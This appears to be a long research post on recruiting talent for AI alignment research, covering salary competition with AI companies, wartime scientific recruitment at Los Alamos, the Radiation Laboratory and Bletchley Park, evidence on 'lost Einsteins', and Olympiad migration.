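### Why alignment funders pay for capabilities research

To hire a researcher, an employer has to offer enough that they turn down their best alternative. For someone who could do either alignment or capabilities research, that alternative is a job in capabilities research, where pay depends on how much money better models will make.

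Suppose a researcher could earn $1.3 million a year at an AI company and would give up $500,000 of it to do alignment research at a non-profit. The non-profit must pay $800,000. If the company's offer doubles to $2.6 million and the researcher will still give up only $500,000, the non-profit must pay $2.1 million. The same grant would then pay for fewer than half as many researchers of the same ability in alignment.

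Pay was rising long before Meta started bidding for researchers. According to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, top pay had reached $500,000 by 2017, and top software engineers were getting more than $700,000 by about 2023. After Meta started bidding, OpenAI gave its staff retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million and let new employees' shares vest sooner. Even rich start-ups could not keep up, and charities are in a weaker position than they are. Thinking Machines Lab lost several leading researchers while it was discussing a valuation of $50 billion (Fortune, 2026).

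Some people accept less money for work they believe in. Jackson reports that 80% of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later, although it was not offering billion-dollar packages. But they owned shares in a company that was growing very fast, so they may not have given up any money by staying.

Paying researchers in shares also creates a problem for alignment research inside companies, because a researcher who finds a reason to delay a model may reduce their own wealth. Anthropic reportedly asks candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. Fortune (2026) quotes one candidate who admitted they would not be happy. Non-profit salaries are smaller, but they don't depend on the next model being released on time.

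Mathematicians and scientists who know little machine learning are mostly outside this market and would otherwise earn a professor's salary. They may want a large premium to leave their subject, as biomedical researchers do, but twice a professor's salary is only about a quarter of the average pay at Anthropic. This pay gap is the best financial argument for recruiting from outside AI, and Meta's hiring drive made it stronger.

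The advantage may not last, because AI companies have begun to hire professors too. Jelani Nelson, a theoretical computer scientist, took leave from Berkeley to join Anthropic, according to The VC Corner's *Anthropic Just Hired a Nobel Laureate, an OpenAI Co-Founder*. Training also improves a recruit's other job options. A topologist funded to spend three years learning how language models work may finish with an offer of a million dollars a year that they could not have had at the start. Alignment still gains something if the offer is for safety work, but otherwise the funder has paid to train a capabilities researcher.

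### What $100 million buys

The table shows how many people a funder could employ for three years with $100 million. The non-profit salary of $300,000 is an assumption, slightly above the bottom of the ranges AI companies advertise. The computing allowance is $15,000 a month, the most the Anthropic Fellows Program gives a project. The mathematicians and Colbourn's fellows get no allowance, on the assumption that they work mainly on theory.

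| Rate of pay | Pay per year | Computing per year | People employed for three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice a professor's salary | $350,000 | $0 | 95 |
| Typical non-profit (assumed) | $300,000 | $180,000 | 69 |
| METR's highest salary | $503,000 | $180,000 | 49 |
| Anthropic's average | $1.28 million | $180,000 | 23 |
| OpenAI's London average | $3.1 million | $180,000 | 10 |
| Colbourn's fellowship | $5 million | $0 | 7 |
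| Deitke's reported package | $62.5 million | $180,000 | 0.5 |

The cost of offices, managers and benefits would reduce all these numbers, especially for the lower-paid researchers. At Deitke's rate, the whole fund would pay for one person for about 19 months.

To justify Anthropic's average pay, a researcher would have to do as much as about three people paid at the non-profit rate. A very good researcher plausibly could, if the funder can identify one. At Deitke's rate, a researcher would have to do as much as about 130 people, and nothing in the measured differences between scientists suggests that a funder could pick such a person in advance.

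The comparison changes if researchers use more computing. If each used $1 million of it a year, the fund would support 26 people at the non-profit rate or 15 at Anthropic's average, so the more expensive researcher would need to be worth only about 1.7 of the others. When equipment costs more than the person using it, an employer saves little by hiring someone cheaper. For a mathematician who needs only a whiteboard, salary is nearly the whole cost.

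### Do the offers prove that some researchers are worth a thousand others?

Advocates of recruiting top scientists could cite Meta's offers as evidence for their strategy. Zuckerberg had strong reasons to get the decision right, and he was apparently willing to pay one 24-year-old about as much as 50 Anthropic employees earn combined. Perhaps he had seen firsthand that a few people produce nearly all the results.

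宁明亮Seerning offers a more mundane explanation, that a company bases its bid on what it would lose if a rival hired the person instead. A failed training run can waste several million dollars, and sometimes more than $10 million, in electricity and wear on the chips, so preventing one failure justifies a very large salary. On this account, most of the premium is paid for whatever job is currently the bottleneck, and it will move to another job when the bottleneck does, even if the person stays just as capable.

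If a company spends $100 billion a year on data centres, a researcher who makes them 0.1% more useful is worth $100 million a year. The researcher can be worth that much by being only slightly better than the next candidate at something that affects every chip. In 2008, the economists Xavier Gabaix and Augustin Landier found a similar pattern among chief executives. They estimated that replacing the 250th most talented with the most talented would raise a company's value by only 0.016%, but in the largest companies that is enough to explain a big difference in pay.

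Secrecy also raises the price of hiring. Someone who has just left OpenAI knows which of its experiments failed, and this knowledge can save a competitor months of work but would be worth much less to an alignment group. Deitke is a partial exception. He was known for his work at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes its research, so Meta was presumably paying for his ability or for rare skills.

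Companies seem to have been paying mostly for experience in building AI models. The largest reported offers went to people who had already built them, and there were no reports of Meta offering $250 million to a Fields medallist. If companies believed that exceptional general ability mattered more than experience, we would expect some of them to have made such offers. Tsimerman's move to OpenAI shows that they do want people with that ability, but his pay is not public.

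An alignment researcher can have a similar effect if every company adopts their method, because a small improvement would then apply to every model. But companies may not adopt it. OpenAI, for example, never released Aaronson's watermark. Meta is much more likely to use a researcher's work if it improves how the company uses its own chips.

If the premium comes from spending on chips, it could fall. 宁明亮Seerning expects salaries to come down if investors lose patience and the companies cut that spending. Alignment funders could then hire the same people for far less. They would be unwise to wait for this, because the companies will probably keep spending while AI keeps improving quickly, which is when alignment research is most urgent.

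### New researchers or new employers?

Much of the bidding gave individual employers major hires without increasing the total number of researchers. Luke Metz, for example, left OpenAI for Thinking Machines Lab in 2024, returned to OpenAI in early 2026 and joined Meta that August.

Alignment funders can make the same mistake. If a non-profit hires someone from Anthropic's alignment team, the field gains only if that person does better work in the new job or Anthropic finds a good replacement from outside the field. Hiring someone from capabilities research adds one person to alignment and removes one from capabilities until their old employer replaces them. Hiring a mathematician also adds one person to alignment, though one without training in alignment research.

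In the worst case, a $100 million fund that spends about $33 million a year would only raise pay. If nobody new entered the field, and employers used the money to outbid one another for the roughly 600 people already in technical AI safety, each would earn about $55,000 more a year and do the same research as before.

The supply of people is not completely fixed. Higher salaries attract students who are still choosing a subject, and most of the 800 applications to Britain's Alignment Project came from people Meta was not trying to hire. A funder could find out whether a particular offer adds a researcher to the field by asking every candidate what they will do if they don't get the job.

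## How scientists were recruited in the Second World War

During the Second World War, the American and British governments persuaded thousands of scientists to drop their own research, often for about the same salary. Colbourn hoped that his fellowship might lead to a Manhattan Project for alignment, named after the programme that built the atomic bomb. A commenter on his post thought that gathering brilliant people had worked for the bomb and for breaking Germany's Enigma cipher. The commenter also noted that those people had not joined for the money, and suggested that large salaries might make up for most people's lack of concern about AI. Whether large salaries could do that depends on why the wartime scientists joined.

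### The Office of Scientific Research and Development

In June 1940, eighteen months before the United States entered the war, the engineer Vannevar Bush went to President Roosevelt with Karl Compton, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and James Conant, president of Harvard. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, they proposed a committee to oversee military research, and Roosevelt quickly agreed. The committee later became part of the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which Bush led.

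OSRD mostly left scientists where they were. Its contracts with universities and companies covered the cost of the research but allowed no profit. Three years after the committee began work, about 1,100 of these contracts were in force, according to The Harvard Crimson's *NDRC Led by Conant Formulates Research*. Universities and other non-profit institutions received more than $330 million (roughly $6 billion in today's money), according to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982). When the office closed, Time wrote that almost every able-bodied American scientist had worked for it in some way.

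A physicist could therefore join the war effort without moving, much as researchers funded by Britain's Alignment Project can stay at their universities. Recruiting was harder for the Radiation Laboratory at MIT and the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, because they needed people to move.

### The Radiation Laboratory

In September 1940 a British delegation brought the Americans a secret device, the cavity magnetron, which produced microwaves powerful enough for a new kind of radar. Alfred Loomis, a wealthy man with a private laboratory, led the committee that had to find people to develop it. Ernest Lawrence, who had won a Nobel Prize for inventing the cyclotron (a particle accelerator), declined to direct the new laboratory but used his contacts to recruit for it, according to Wikipedia's *MIT Radiation Laboratory*. He recruited its director, Lee DuBridge of the University of Rochester.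 Isidor Rabi of Columbia University became DuBridge's deputy.

The government approved the contract on 25 October 1940. A few days later, about 600 scientists came to Boston for a conference on applied nuclear physics, where some noticed a surprising number of private meetings. By the end of the conference the laboratory had its core staff, and in December they were testing a primitive radar on an MIT rooftop.

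Later recruits often knew almost nothing about the job. In an interview for the engineering-history site ETHW, *Oral-History:Gerald F. Tape*, Tape recalls that his eminent colleague Robert Bacher had left Cornell for what Tape knew only as a laboratory at MIT. Tape joined in February 1942. Louis Moose says in another ETHW interview, *Oral-History:Louis F. Moose*, that he had never heard of radar. His low draft number meant the army would soon call him up, and his draft board had offered him a job designing electrical conduits for battleships instead, but the Radiation Laboratory sounded more intriguing.

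By 1945 the laboratory employed 3,500 people and was spending nearly $4 million a month. Its airborne radar helped defeat German submarines, which sank 117 Allied ships in November 1942 but only nine in September and October 1943 combined.

### Los Alamos

When Robert Oppenheimer began recruiting for Los Alamos, the Radiation Laboratory and other projects had already taken many of the physicists he wanted. According to Seidel's *“Military laboratory” evolves into academic outpost*, he started with the groups that had been doing calculations and measurements for the bomb under his direction. He then recruited a team from Princeton, led by Robert Wilson, whose method of separating uranium the government had just abandoned. Wilson compared his team to professional soldiers with nothing to do, and they all signed up together.

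Nobody had told Henry Smyth, the Princeton professor in charge of them, and he complained to Conant. From then on, Conant asked a candidate's superior before Oppenheimer approached the candidate. If the candidate hesitated, Conant or General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, wrote to explain how important the sacrifice was.

Even so, in January 1943 Oppenheimer reported that only Bacher had agreed to come. Groves wanted the scientists to become army officers, and Oppenheimer had accepted this. Bacher and Rabi were horrified when they found out, because they thought a laboratory under military orders would lose its scientific independence. Groves agreed to keep it civilian until at least January 1944. When Bacher joined, he handed in a resignation that would take effect the day the laboratory became military, which it never did. Rabi stayed at the Radiation Laboratory and advised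 Los Alamos as a consultant.

Oppenheimer set out to recruit 33 physicists, and 15 came. John Van Vleck stayed at Harvard, even though Conant was its president, but served on a committee that reviewed the laboratory's plans. Lawrence would not release Franz Kurie. Felix Bloch came but left to work on radar, and Oppenheimer's deputy, Edward Condon, soon resigned over Groves's secrecy rules.

The acceptance rate was only 45%, even with the government's authority behind the requests, which is a reason to be less hopeful about writing to Fields medallists. But many of the physicists Oppenheimer wanted were already doing war work. Rabi, for example, was helping to run a laboratory whose radar was about to turn the fight against German submarines in the Allies' favour, so he may well have been more useful there.

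Oppenheimer could tell candidates that they would help develop "an instrument of war". According to Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos*, only the scientific staff could learn anything about the work before they arrived, and physicists could see for themselves why it mattered. Some candidates needed little persuading. The Nuclear Museum quotes Robert Christy, a former student of Oppenheimer's, who said he would "more or less follow him to the ends of the earth".

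The pay was unremarkable. Los Alamos paid academics at their old monthly rate, but for twelve months a year instead of ten, so someone who had earned $3,000 a year now got $3,600. Most younger scientists were on an OSRD scale based on their degrees and how long ago they had earned them. Some technicians earned more than the young physicists they worked with. The Radiation Laboratory probably paid on similar principles, since OSRD funded it.

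Work started quickly because the recruits already knew most of the physics. Oppenheimer arrived at Los Alamos in March 1943, and in April his colleague Robert Serber lectured the newcomers on what physicists had worked out about the bomb. The groups also brought equipment, including a cyclotron borrowed from Harvard and two accelerators from Wisconsin. The first test explosion came 28 months after Oppenheimer arrived.

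### Bletchley Park

Britain's codebreaking agency, the Government Code and Cypher School, began looking for recruits well before the war. Its head, Alastair Denniston, had broken German naval codes in the First World War, and several of his old colleagues had returned to Oxford and Cambridge. *'Bright chaps for hush-hush jobs'* (Smith, 2018) quotes him as saying that they "knew the type required". One of them, the ancient historian Frank Adcock, searched the staff and student lists of both universities (*Cambridge Alumni*, Churchill College, Cambridge, 2022). Spartacus Educational's *Bletchley Park* quotes a colleague who remembered Denniston dining at Oxford and Cambridge colleges and coming home with promises from academics to attend a training course.

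The recruits then recruited others. Gordon Welchman, a Cambridge mathematician, brought in his former students Joan Clarke and John Herivel, who both became well-known codebreakers. Recruiters could not describe the job, so they hinted at it over sherry.

Denniston wanted people with first-class degrees and preferred them young. In 1937 the agency turned down a 33-year-old as too old, though Welchman was the same age when he arrived two years later. The agency paid "men of the Professor type" £600 a year, according to a letter quoted in Spartacus Educational's *Enigma Machine*. British professors then earned roughly £1,000 and lecturers about half that, so joining meant a small raise for a young lecturer and a large pay cut for a professor.

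Some well-qualified men disliked the idea of a desk job in wartime, so officials had instructions to use emergency powers, if necessary, to make good candidates attend an interview, and to put forward suitable people even if they had said they did not want to be considered. Leaving was even harder. Donald Michie, who later became a pioneer of AI, requested a transfer to the North African desert after his father asked whether he had thought of active service, but his superior sent him back to his desk.

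When war broke out in September 1939, Alan Turing began designing the bombe, an electromechanical machine for attacking Enigma, and Welchman soon improved the design. The first bombe arrived in May 1940. But *Bletchley Park and Big Science* (Smith, 2021) argues that the popular story of eccentric geniuses leaves out most of what happened next. The agency had about 200 staff at the start of the war, and by January 1945, 8,955 people worked at Bletchley Park. Each bombe needed ten operators to run around the clock, and the agency eventually had about 200 bombes in Britain. Members of the women's naval service did most of the work of operating them.

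The National Archives' *Record revealed* describes how Turing, Welchman and two colleagues wrote directly to Winston Churchill in October 1941 to complain about bottlenecks. One of the main ones was a shortage of women for clerical and machine work. The bombe supports the view that a few people's ideas can matter enormously, since two thousand operators could not have invented it. But by then the people with the ideas were waiting for ordinary staff. An alignment funder who spent the whole budget on a few brilliant theorists could leave them with nobody to build and run their experiments.

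### Young people and famous ones

Most wartime recruits were young and not yet eminent, unlike Colbourn's candidates. The scientific and technical staff at Los Alamos were under 30 on average. Richard Feynman was 24 when he arrived, and Turing was 27 when he joined Bletchley full time. Oppenheimer was 38 when Groves chose him, despite concern that he had no Nobel Prize and would be directing people who had one, according to OSTI's *Establishing Los Alamos*. Many of the people now associated with these places became famous during or after the war, so the teams look more eminent in hindsight than they were.

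Some recruits were already eminent. Enrico Fermi had a Nobel Prize when he moved to Los Alamos in 1944, and Hans Bethe, who led the theorists there, had written the standard summary of nuclear physics. But the laboratory needed only a few senior scientists, and had the most trouble finding junior scientists and skilled technicians. The best-known people were often most useful as recruiters. Lawrence helped find the Radiation Laboratory's director, though he never joined its staff himself, and Bacher's move to MIT was enough to attract Tape.

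Some of the little-known recruits had already shown unusual ability. Turing had published one of the founding papers of computer science at 24. Welchman had taught Clarke and Herivel himself, and a teacher who has watched a student solve problems for a year or more has much better evidence of ability than a recruiter with a test score. But recruiters who rely on such evidence find only people they already know. Denniston rarely wrote to universities other than Oxford and Cambridge, and for one post he did not contact the women's colleges because he already had one good female candidate.

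The wartime record supports hiring a few respected scientists and letting them choose gifted young people, which is closer to what Stuart Russell did at Berkeley than to a fellowship for Fields medallists. We cannot tell from it how often such a plan works, because people remember the projects that succeeded. Germany's nuclear programme had Werner Heisenberg, one of the greatest physicists alive, and never got a reactor working. His leadership did not make up for the programme's disadvantages, which included having far less money than the Manhattan Project.

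### After the war

Gross and Sampat (2020), in *America, Jump-started*, used data on all the inventions OSRD had funded. They found that its spending started technology clusters across the country, with more high-tech start-ups and jobs, and that these effects lasted until at least the 1970s. American invention also shifted permanently towards the technologies OSRD had funded. The American Economic Association's *Research Highlights Podcast* gives the example of the area along Route 128, a highway outside Boston, which was the country's leading technology district before Silicon Valley.

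This effect looks much more durable than that of the British and American research grants whose recipients drifted back to their old topics. Yet most of the Radiation Laboratory's staff also went back, returning to universities when it closed at the end of 1945. Gross and Sampat think the clusters lasted because inventors and firms gain from being near one another and because growth in a place leads to more growth. The firms also had customers, since industry produced $1.5 billion worth of radar to the laboratory's designs.

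These results measure what public money did for places and technologies, so they cannot show whether it mattered which scientists the government recruited. But they are a reason to think that a large alignment centre, with companies and students around it, could outlast its founders' interest, though it would need someone to want what it produces as much as the armed forces wanted radar.

### Which conditions could a funder reproduce?

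Fear of Germany made scientists much easier to recruit. Bethe, Fermi and several others at Los Alamos had left Europe because of fascism. Even scientists in no immediate danger joined early. The Radiation Laboratory began work fourteen months before the United States entered the war, according to MIT News' *RadLab evolves into modern RLE*. But German bombs were already falling on London by then. By contrast, many scientists still doubt that AI could kill everyone, and some who do worry about it would rather have a treaty than more research.

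High pay might persuade a doubter to take an alignment job, as the commenter on Colbourn's post suggested, but it would not give them a reason to work on the parts of the problem that matter most rather than the parts they find most interesting. People who turn down alignment work may also do harm elsewhere. A physicist who chose radar over the bomb was still helping to defeat Germany, whereas a machine-learning researcher who rejects an alignment job may make AI more capable.

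The war also removed many of the alternatives that recruiters now compete with. Governments had redirected most research, Wilson's team had lost its project, and young men like Moose faced the draft if they did nothing. A mathematician today would be giving up a thriving research programme, so a funder has to offer something in return, most obviously money. The main exceptions are people like Tsimerman, who expects AI to overtake mathematicians soon and so has less to lose.

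Very unequal pay would also cause trouble. Managers at Los Alamos and Bletchley struggled with complaints from people who did similar work for different salaries, and those differences were tiny compared with the pay gap between a $5 million fellow and an alignment researcher in the same office.

No private funder has Groves's authority or the power to compel an interview, and a government would find it hard to justify such powers in peacetime. But Conant's habit of asking the employer first is easy to copy. Universities already give professors leave to work on AI safety, as Aaronson's did. Recruiters could also ask leaders whom scientists trust to help. Physicists often moved to Los Alamos or MIT because someone they admired had asked them or had gone first, while the person who planned to email Tao in 2022 was a stranger to him. An invitation from Tsimerman or Bengio would take almost no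 effort and be far more persuasive than one from a stranger.

Most wartime scientists worked on problems close to their own fields. Physicists who had built particle accelerators already understood the high-frequency electronics that radar needed, so they probably avoided most of the pivot penalty. Bletchley is a better precedent for hiring complete outsiders, because few of its classicists and mathematicians had ever broken a cipher, although they could learn from experienced codebreakers. Those codebreakers were partly wrong about whom to hire. Linguists and classicists had done well in the First World War, so Britain's codebreaking agency kept looking for them in the 1930s, even though machine ciphers like Enigma made mathematicians far more important. There is even less evidence to settle whether alignment needs a mathematician like Terence Tao or Peter Scholze.

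Each of the three projects also began with good evidence that its problem had a solution. The Radiation Laboratory had the magnetron. Theorists meeting at Berkeley in 1942 had concluded that an atomic bomb was feasible. Polish codebreakers had already broken Enigma for a time with the help of machines, although some people in the British agency still thought it was unbreakable. Alignment researchers have no comparable demonstration that anyone can control a system much more capable than people.

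Wartime scientists could also tell when an idea had failed. Codebreakers could see whether a message had turned into readable German, and radar engineers could check whether a set detected an aircraft. In 1944 measurements at Los Alamos showed that the simplest design for a plutonium bomb would not work, and Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around a different one within weeks. Alignment researchers can run similar tests on today's models, but they have not agreed on how to test whether a method will still work on far more capable ones. Scientists at a government alignment laboratory modelled on Los Alamos would therefore have to spend part of their time working out what they were supposed to deliver.

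## Able people who never get the chance to do research

Britain's codebreaking agency looked for recruits mainly at Oxford and Cambridge, so it could not find a gifted person who had left school at 14. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould thought it nearly certain that people as talented as Einstein had "lived and died in cotton fields and sweatshops". Economists call such people "lost Einsteins". If there are many of them, a funder could increase the number of exceptional researchers without persuading famous scientists to change field or waiting for more capable people to be born.

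These people's counterfactual contribution would also be large, because no other research suffers if someone becomes an alignment researcher instead of selling insurance for 40 years. When Tsimerman moves to AI safety, by contrast, mathematics loses some of his time.

### Who becomes an inventor

In *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?*, Bell, Chetty and colleagues (2019) linked the patent records of 1.2 million American inventors to tax records showing their parents' incomes. Children from the richest 1% of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-median incomes. White children were about three times as likely as black children, and women made up fewer than one in five inventors, even among those born around 1980.

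Bell and colleagues found that New York schoolchildren's mathematics scores at about age eight predicted who would later invent something. But the scores explained less than a third of the gap in invention rates between rich and poor children, a small part of the gap between black and white children, and almost none of the gap between boys and girls. By about age 13, scores explained roughly half of the income gap, because poorer children had fallen behind. So a funder who looks for overlooked talent at 18 will find less of it than there was at age eight.

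Children whose families moved to an innovative area when they were young were also more likely to become inventors, and they tended to invent the same kinds of things as the adults around them. Girls followed the example of women inventors but not of men. Moving a child from a neighbourhood at the 25th percentile for innovation to one at the 75th would raise the child's chance of becoming an inventor by 37%, according to Equitable Growth's *New research suggests early exposure to innovation is more effective than financial incentives*. This is encouraging for mentoring programmes, but the mentors' field matters, because placing gifted students among AI engineers will probably produce AI engineers rather than alignment researchers.

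Free university does not close the gap by itself. Finland charges no tuition, but Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues (2023) report in *Parental Education and Invention* that children of the richest Finns are also about ten times as likely to invent as children of the poorest. Much of the difference disappears when they account for the parents' education. In the 1970s, Finland replaced early selection with comprehensive schools, which weakened the influence of parents' education.

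An earlier paper from the same group seems to give ability a much larger role. Marginal Revolution's *The social origins of inventors* (2017) quotes its finding that IQ accounts for 66% of the variation the model captures in who becomes an inventor, and parental education for 16%. But IQ can be the best predictor of who invents and still explain only part of the gap in invention rates between rich and poor. The IQ scores also come from Finnish army tests of conscripts aged about 20, and good schools may have raised some of the scores by then.

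### Are the very ablest lost too?

Most patents are for modest improvements, so Bell's results provide little direct evidence about people who might transform a field. Even the study's top group, the inventors with the most cited patents, is far larger than the group of Fields medallists. A school test at age eight also can't distinguish a child who is one in a hundred from one who is one in a million.

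Bell and colleagues found that poor children are as scarce among highly cited inventors as among inventors in general. If the most gifted people usually overcame poverty, poor children would be better represented among the highly cited. This is some evidence that poverty holds back potentially exceptional inventors as well as ordinary ones. When Bell and colleagues later modelled policies to increase innovation, they assumed that a child's opportunities are unrelated to how good an inventor the child could be.

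Nobel laureates provide better evidence about top scientists. In *Access to Opportunity in the Sciences*, Novosad, Asher and colleagues (2024) identified the father's occupation for 715 of the 739 people who won a science or economics prize between 1901 and 2023, and estimated where each father ranked in his country by income and education. The average laureate's father was at the 87th percentile for income and the 90th for education. Women who won had even richer fathers, which suggests that family money helped them past obstacles that men did not face.

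Novosad and colleagues conclude that more than three-quarters of children born with the greatest scientific potential never fulfil it, if such potential is equally common in all families. If laureates came evenly from all families above some cut-off and from none below it, an average rank of 87 for their fathers would put the cut-off at the 74th percentile, and an average of 90 would put it at the 80th. When Novosad and colleagues ranked the fathers against everyone in the world, the average rose to 95, as if all laureates came from the richest tenth of humanity. That average has hardly changed since 1901.

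The assumption of equal potential is probably false within countries, since successful parents may pass on genes that help their children in science. Novosad and colleagues accept this but doubt that it explains most of the gap, and they find a genetic explanation for the differences between countries implausible. Even if they have overestimated the loss by half, a great many people are missing from science. Recruiters can't help some of them, though, because a child who goes hungry or never learns to read won't have Einstein's ability at 25, even if they were born with his potential.

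### Olympiad contestants who want to leave

Mathematical Olympiad contestants are much easier to help, because they have already been identified through competition. Those from poor countries publish less than contestants from rich countries with the same scores, and one reason may be that they can't get to the best universities.

*Why U.S. Immigration Barriers Matter for the Global Advancement of Science* (Agarwal, Ganguli and colleagues, 2021) followed about 2,200 people who won Olympiad medals between 1981 and 2000. Among medallists from the same country with the same score, those who moved to the United States produced about five times as much mathematics, weighted by citations, as those who stayed at home. Those who moved to other countries produced about three times as much as those who stayed.

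Moving probably caused only part of this. The medallists who emigrated may have been more ambitious or more devoted to mathematics than their scores show. Agarwal and colleagues also could find a current job and location for only 55% of the medallists, and assumed that the rest had stayed at home. People who are hard to trace online have usually published little, so this assumption makes staying at home look worse than it is.

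Two other economists, Shulamit Kahn and Megan MacGarvie, have better evidence of cause and effect. They compared foreign scientists whose Fulbright scholarships required them to leave the United States after their PhDs with similar scientists who were free to stay. Having to leave hurt the research of those from poor countries but made little difference to those from rich ones. So any well-funded research system may provide the benefit, and an alignment funder could bring people to London or Toronto instead of California.

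In 2019 Agarwal and colleagues also surveyed 610 Olympiad contestants, most of whom had competed recently. Among those from developing countries, 66% would have liked to study in the United States as undergraduates, but only 25% did. About half studied in their home country, although only 11% had wanted to.

They then estimated what would happen if everyone who wanted to study in the United States could. The share of contestants living there would rise from 15% to 41%, the share staying at home would fall from 67% to 48%, and the share in other countries would fall from 19% to 11%. If someone at home produces 1 unit of research, the increase in output is

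(0.48 × 1 + 0.41 × 5.2 + 0.11 × 3.2) ÷ (0.67 × 1 + 0.15 × 5.2 + 0.19 × 3.2) = 1.44

or 44%. Agarwal and colleagues got 42% because they subtracted one from each of the two multipliers. The version they published in a journal, *Why U.S. immigration matters for the global advancement of science* (2023), gives a gain of up to 50%. All these figures treat the whole advantage of migrants as an effect of moving. Suppose instead that moving merely doubled the output of someone who would otherwise have stayed at home, and did nothing for someone who would have gone to a third country. The gain would then be about 9%.

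Money seems to be a bigger obstacle than immigration rules for these students. When Agarwal and colleagues asked why people had not applied to American universities, 57% of those from developing countries said cost was a very important reason. About 11% to 15% of respondents said the same of the immigration climate. Students from developing countries also chose a funded place over an unfunded one at a better university 81% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues therefore recommend scholarships ahead of green cards, which allow permanent residence.

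This may be the wrong advice for adults. A researcher with a job offer will have a salary but still needs a work permit, whereas a 17-year-old who can't pay the fees never reaches the point of needing one. American policy has also become stricter since the survey. In September 2025 the government imposed a $100,000 charge on new petitions to bring in people from outside the country on the H-1B, its main visa for skilled workers. For a non-profit paying a researcher $300,000 a year, the charge equals a third of the first year's salary.

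### What helps

The best experiment on bringing overlooked students into science took place at an elite technical university in the north-eastern United States. From 2014 to 2016, the university filled its summer programmes partly by lottery, and *Diversifying the STEM Pipeline* (Cohodes, Ho and Robles, 2024) compared students who were offered a place with those who were not. The trial covered 2,084 high-school students, according to J-PAL's *The Effects of STEM Summer Programs on College Major, Persistence, and Graduation*. They were strong students, mostly from groups under-represented in science.

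An offer raised the chance of earning a degree from an elite university by 9 to 15 percentage points. Among students without an offer, 52% earned a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics within six years. The figure was 64% both for those offered a six-week residential course and for those offered a one-week course. Cohodes and colleagues think the programmes worked mainly by teaching students how university applications work and encouraging them to aim higher. That is good news for a funder, because a week of lessons and advice is cheap. *Residential versus Online* (2024) reports that a mostly online version also raised graduation rates but had little effect on the number of science degrees.

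Nobody knows how many of these students will become researchers, let alone exceptional ones, and the same is true of most gifted programmes. *Improving Gifted Talent Development Can Help Solve Multiple Consequential Real-World Problems* reports that gifted students earn doctorates, patents and university tenure at two to eight times the general rate. That comparison is mostly evidence of the students' ability, not of the programmes' effect.

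There is better evidence that schools overlook able children. When a large school district in Florida began testing all its seven- and eight-year-olds, instead of waiting for teachers and parents to nominate them, it found many more gifted pupils from poor, black and Hispanic families. The economists David Card and Laura Giuliano, who studied the change, found that the newly identified pupils had met the same standards as everyone else.

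A few programmes try to bring overlooked people into AI safety. ILINA, in Nairobi, trains African researchers. Impact Academy started a fellowship to place scientists from around the world with safety organisations, and SPAR pairs newcomers with mentors online, so participants don't need visas. Open Philanthropy has paid for international students to attend leading American and British universities. It is hard to tell how many of these people would otherwise have been lost to research. A student who wins a place at Oxford and applies to an AI safety funder for the fees, for example, has already been noticed by a university and already knows about the field.

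### How soon they could contribute

An alignment organisation can hire a trained adult once it has arranged funding and a visa, but an 18-year-old first needs a degree and some research training. The table gives rough estimates of how long each group would take to start doing useful work.

| Who | Main obstacle | Years until useful work |
|---|---|---|
| Trained researcher | Visa, or money to move | 1–2 |
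| Recent graduate | No mentor or paid training place | 2–3 |
| Student aged 18 | University fees | 5–8 |
| Child aged 8 | Nobody has noticed them | 15–18 |

An 18-year-old found at the end of 2026 would therefore start contributing between 2031 and 2034. Testing young children would probably uncover the most hidden talent, but those children would take nearly as long to start contributing as people who are not yet born.

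The Olympiad figures allow a rough estimate of how many researchers scholarships would produce. About 570 people a year took part between 2009 and 2018. If 26% of them wanted to study in the United States but couldn't, as the survey suggests, that is about 150 a year. Paying $80,000 a year for four years would cost $320,000 per student, or $48 million for each year's group. If one in ten later chose alignment, the field would gain 15 researchers for $3.2 million each, not counting salaries. One in ten may be optimistic, since only 22% of earlier contestants earned a PhD in mathematics. Some of the 15 would also have become researchers without a scholarship.

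Trained adults look much cheaper. Suppose it costs $50,000 to get somebody a visa and move them, and another $250,000 for a trial fellowship. If half turn out to be useful, each useful person costs $600,000. But nobody has counted how many such people there are. Employers like METR could start by recording how often they lose a good candidate because of visa problems.

### More people or abler people?

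Srinivasa Ramanujan is the most famous example of someone who nearly missed the chance to do research. He was a clerk in Madras with no degree when he sent some of his theorems to the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy in January 1913. He arrived in England 15 months later and became a Fellow of the Royal Society within five years of arriving. People who are never given such a chance can therefore be as able as anybody alive. But Yudkowsky and Soares want people one or two steps beyond Einstein or von Neumann, and a wider search is unlikely to find many of them.

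Suppose ability follows a bell curve and science currently finds its best people among a million candidates. The best will be about 4.75 standard deviations above average. Among ten million equally good candidates, the best will be about 5.2 standard deviations above average, which is only about seven points higher on the scale used for IQ. If output is lognormal, and its logarithm has a standard deviation of 1 and depends only on this ability, the new best researcher will produce about 1.6 times as much as the old one. But there will be ten times as many people at or above the old best researcher's level.

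Giving able people the chance to do research would provide nearly all the benefits of creating more capable people, and sooner, if one accepts only the modest claim that an exceptional researcher is worth many ordinary ones. It would not be enough if alignment needs people more capable than anyone now alive.

Yudkowsky's list of objections to hiring famous geniuses suggests a possibility between recruiting top scientists and creating more capable people, which is that the necessary talent exists but is very rare. If one person in 100 million has it, about 80 people alive today do. If talent is spread evenly and opportunity is as unequal as Novosad's global figures imply, about 70 of them grew up in places that rarely produce leading scientists. Searching for them would make more sense than approaching another Fields medallist, if anyone knew what to look for. Hardy could recognise Ramanujan's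 talent from a letter because he could tell that the theorems were extraordinary and could try to prove them. An unknown alignment researcher has no equally convincing work to send.

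## What creating more capable researchers would take

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suspect that nobody alive has enough talent to solve alignment, in which case even a worldwide search for talent would fail. They therefore want to create people more intelligent than anyone now living.

### Yudkowsky and Soares's argument

Scientists often cling to a theory until experiments have contradicted it many times. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this is usually harmless because one alchemist's mistake doesn't kill everyone, whereas a mistake in building superhuman AI would. They hope that enhanced researchers, while still making plenty of mistakes, would know how far to trust their own judgement in an unfamiliar subject.

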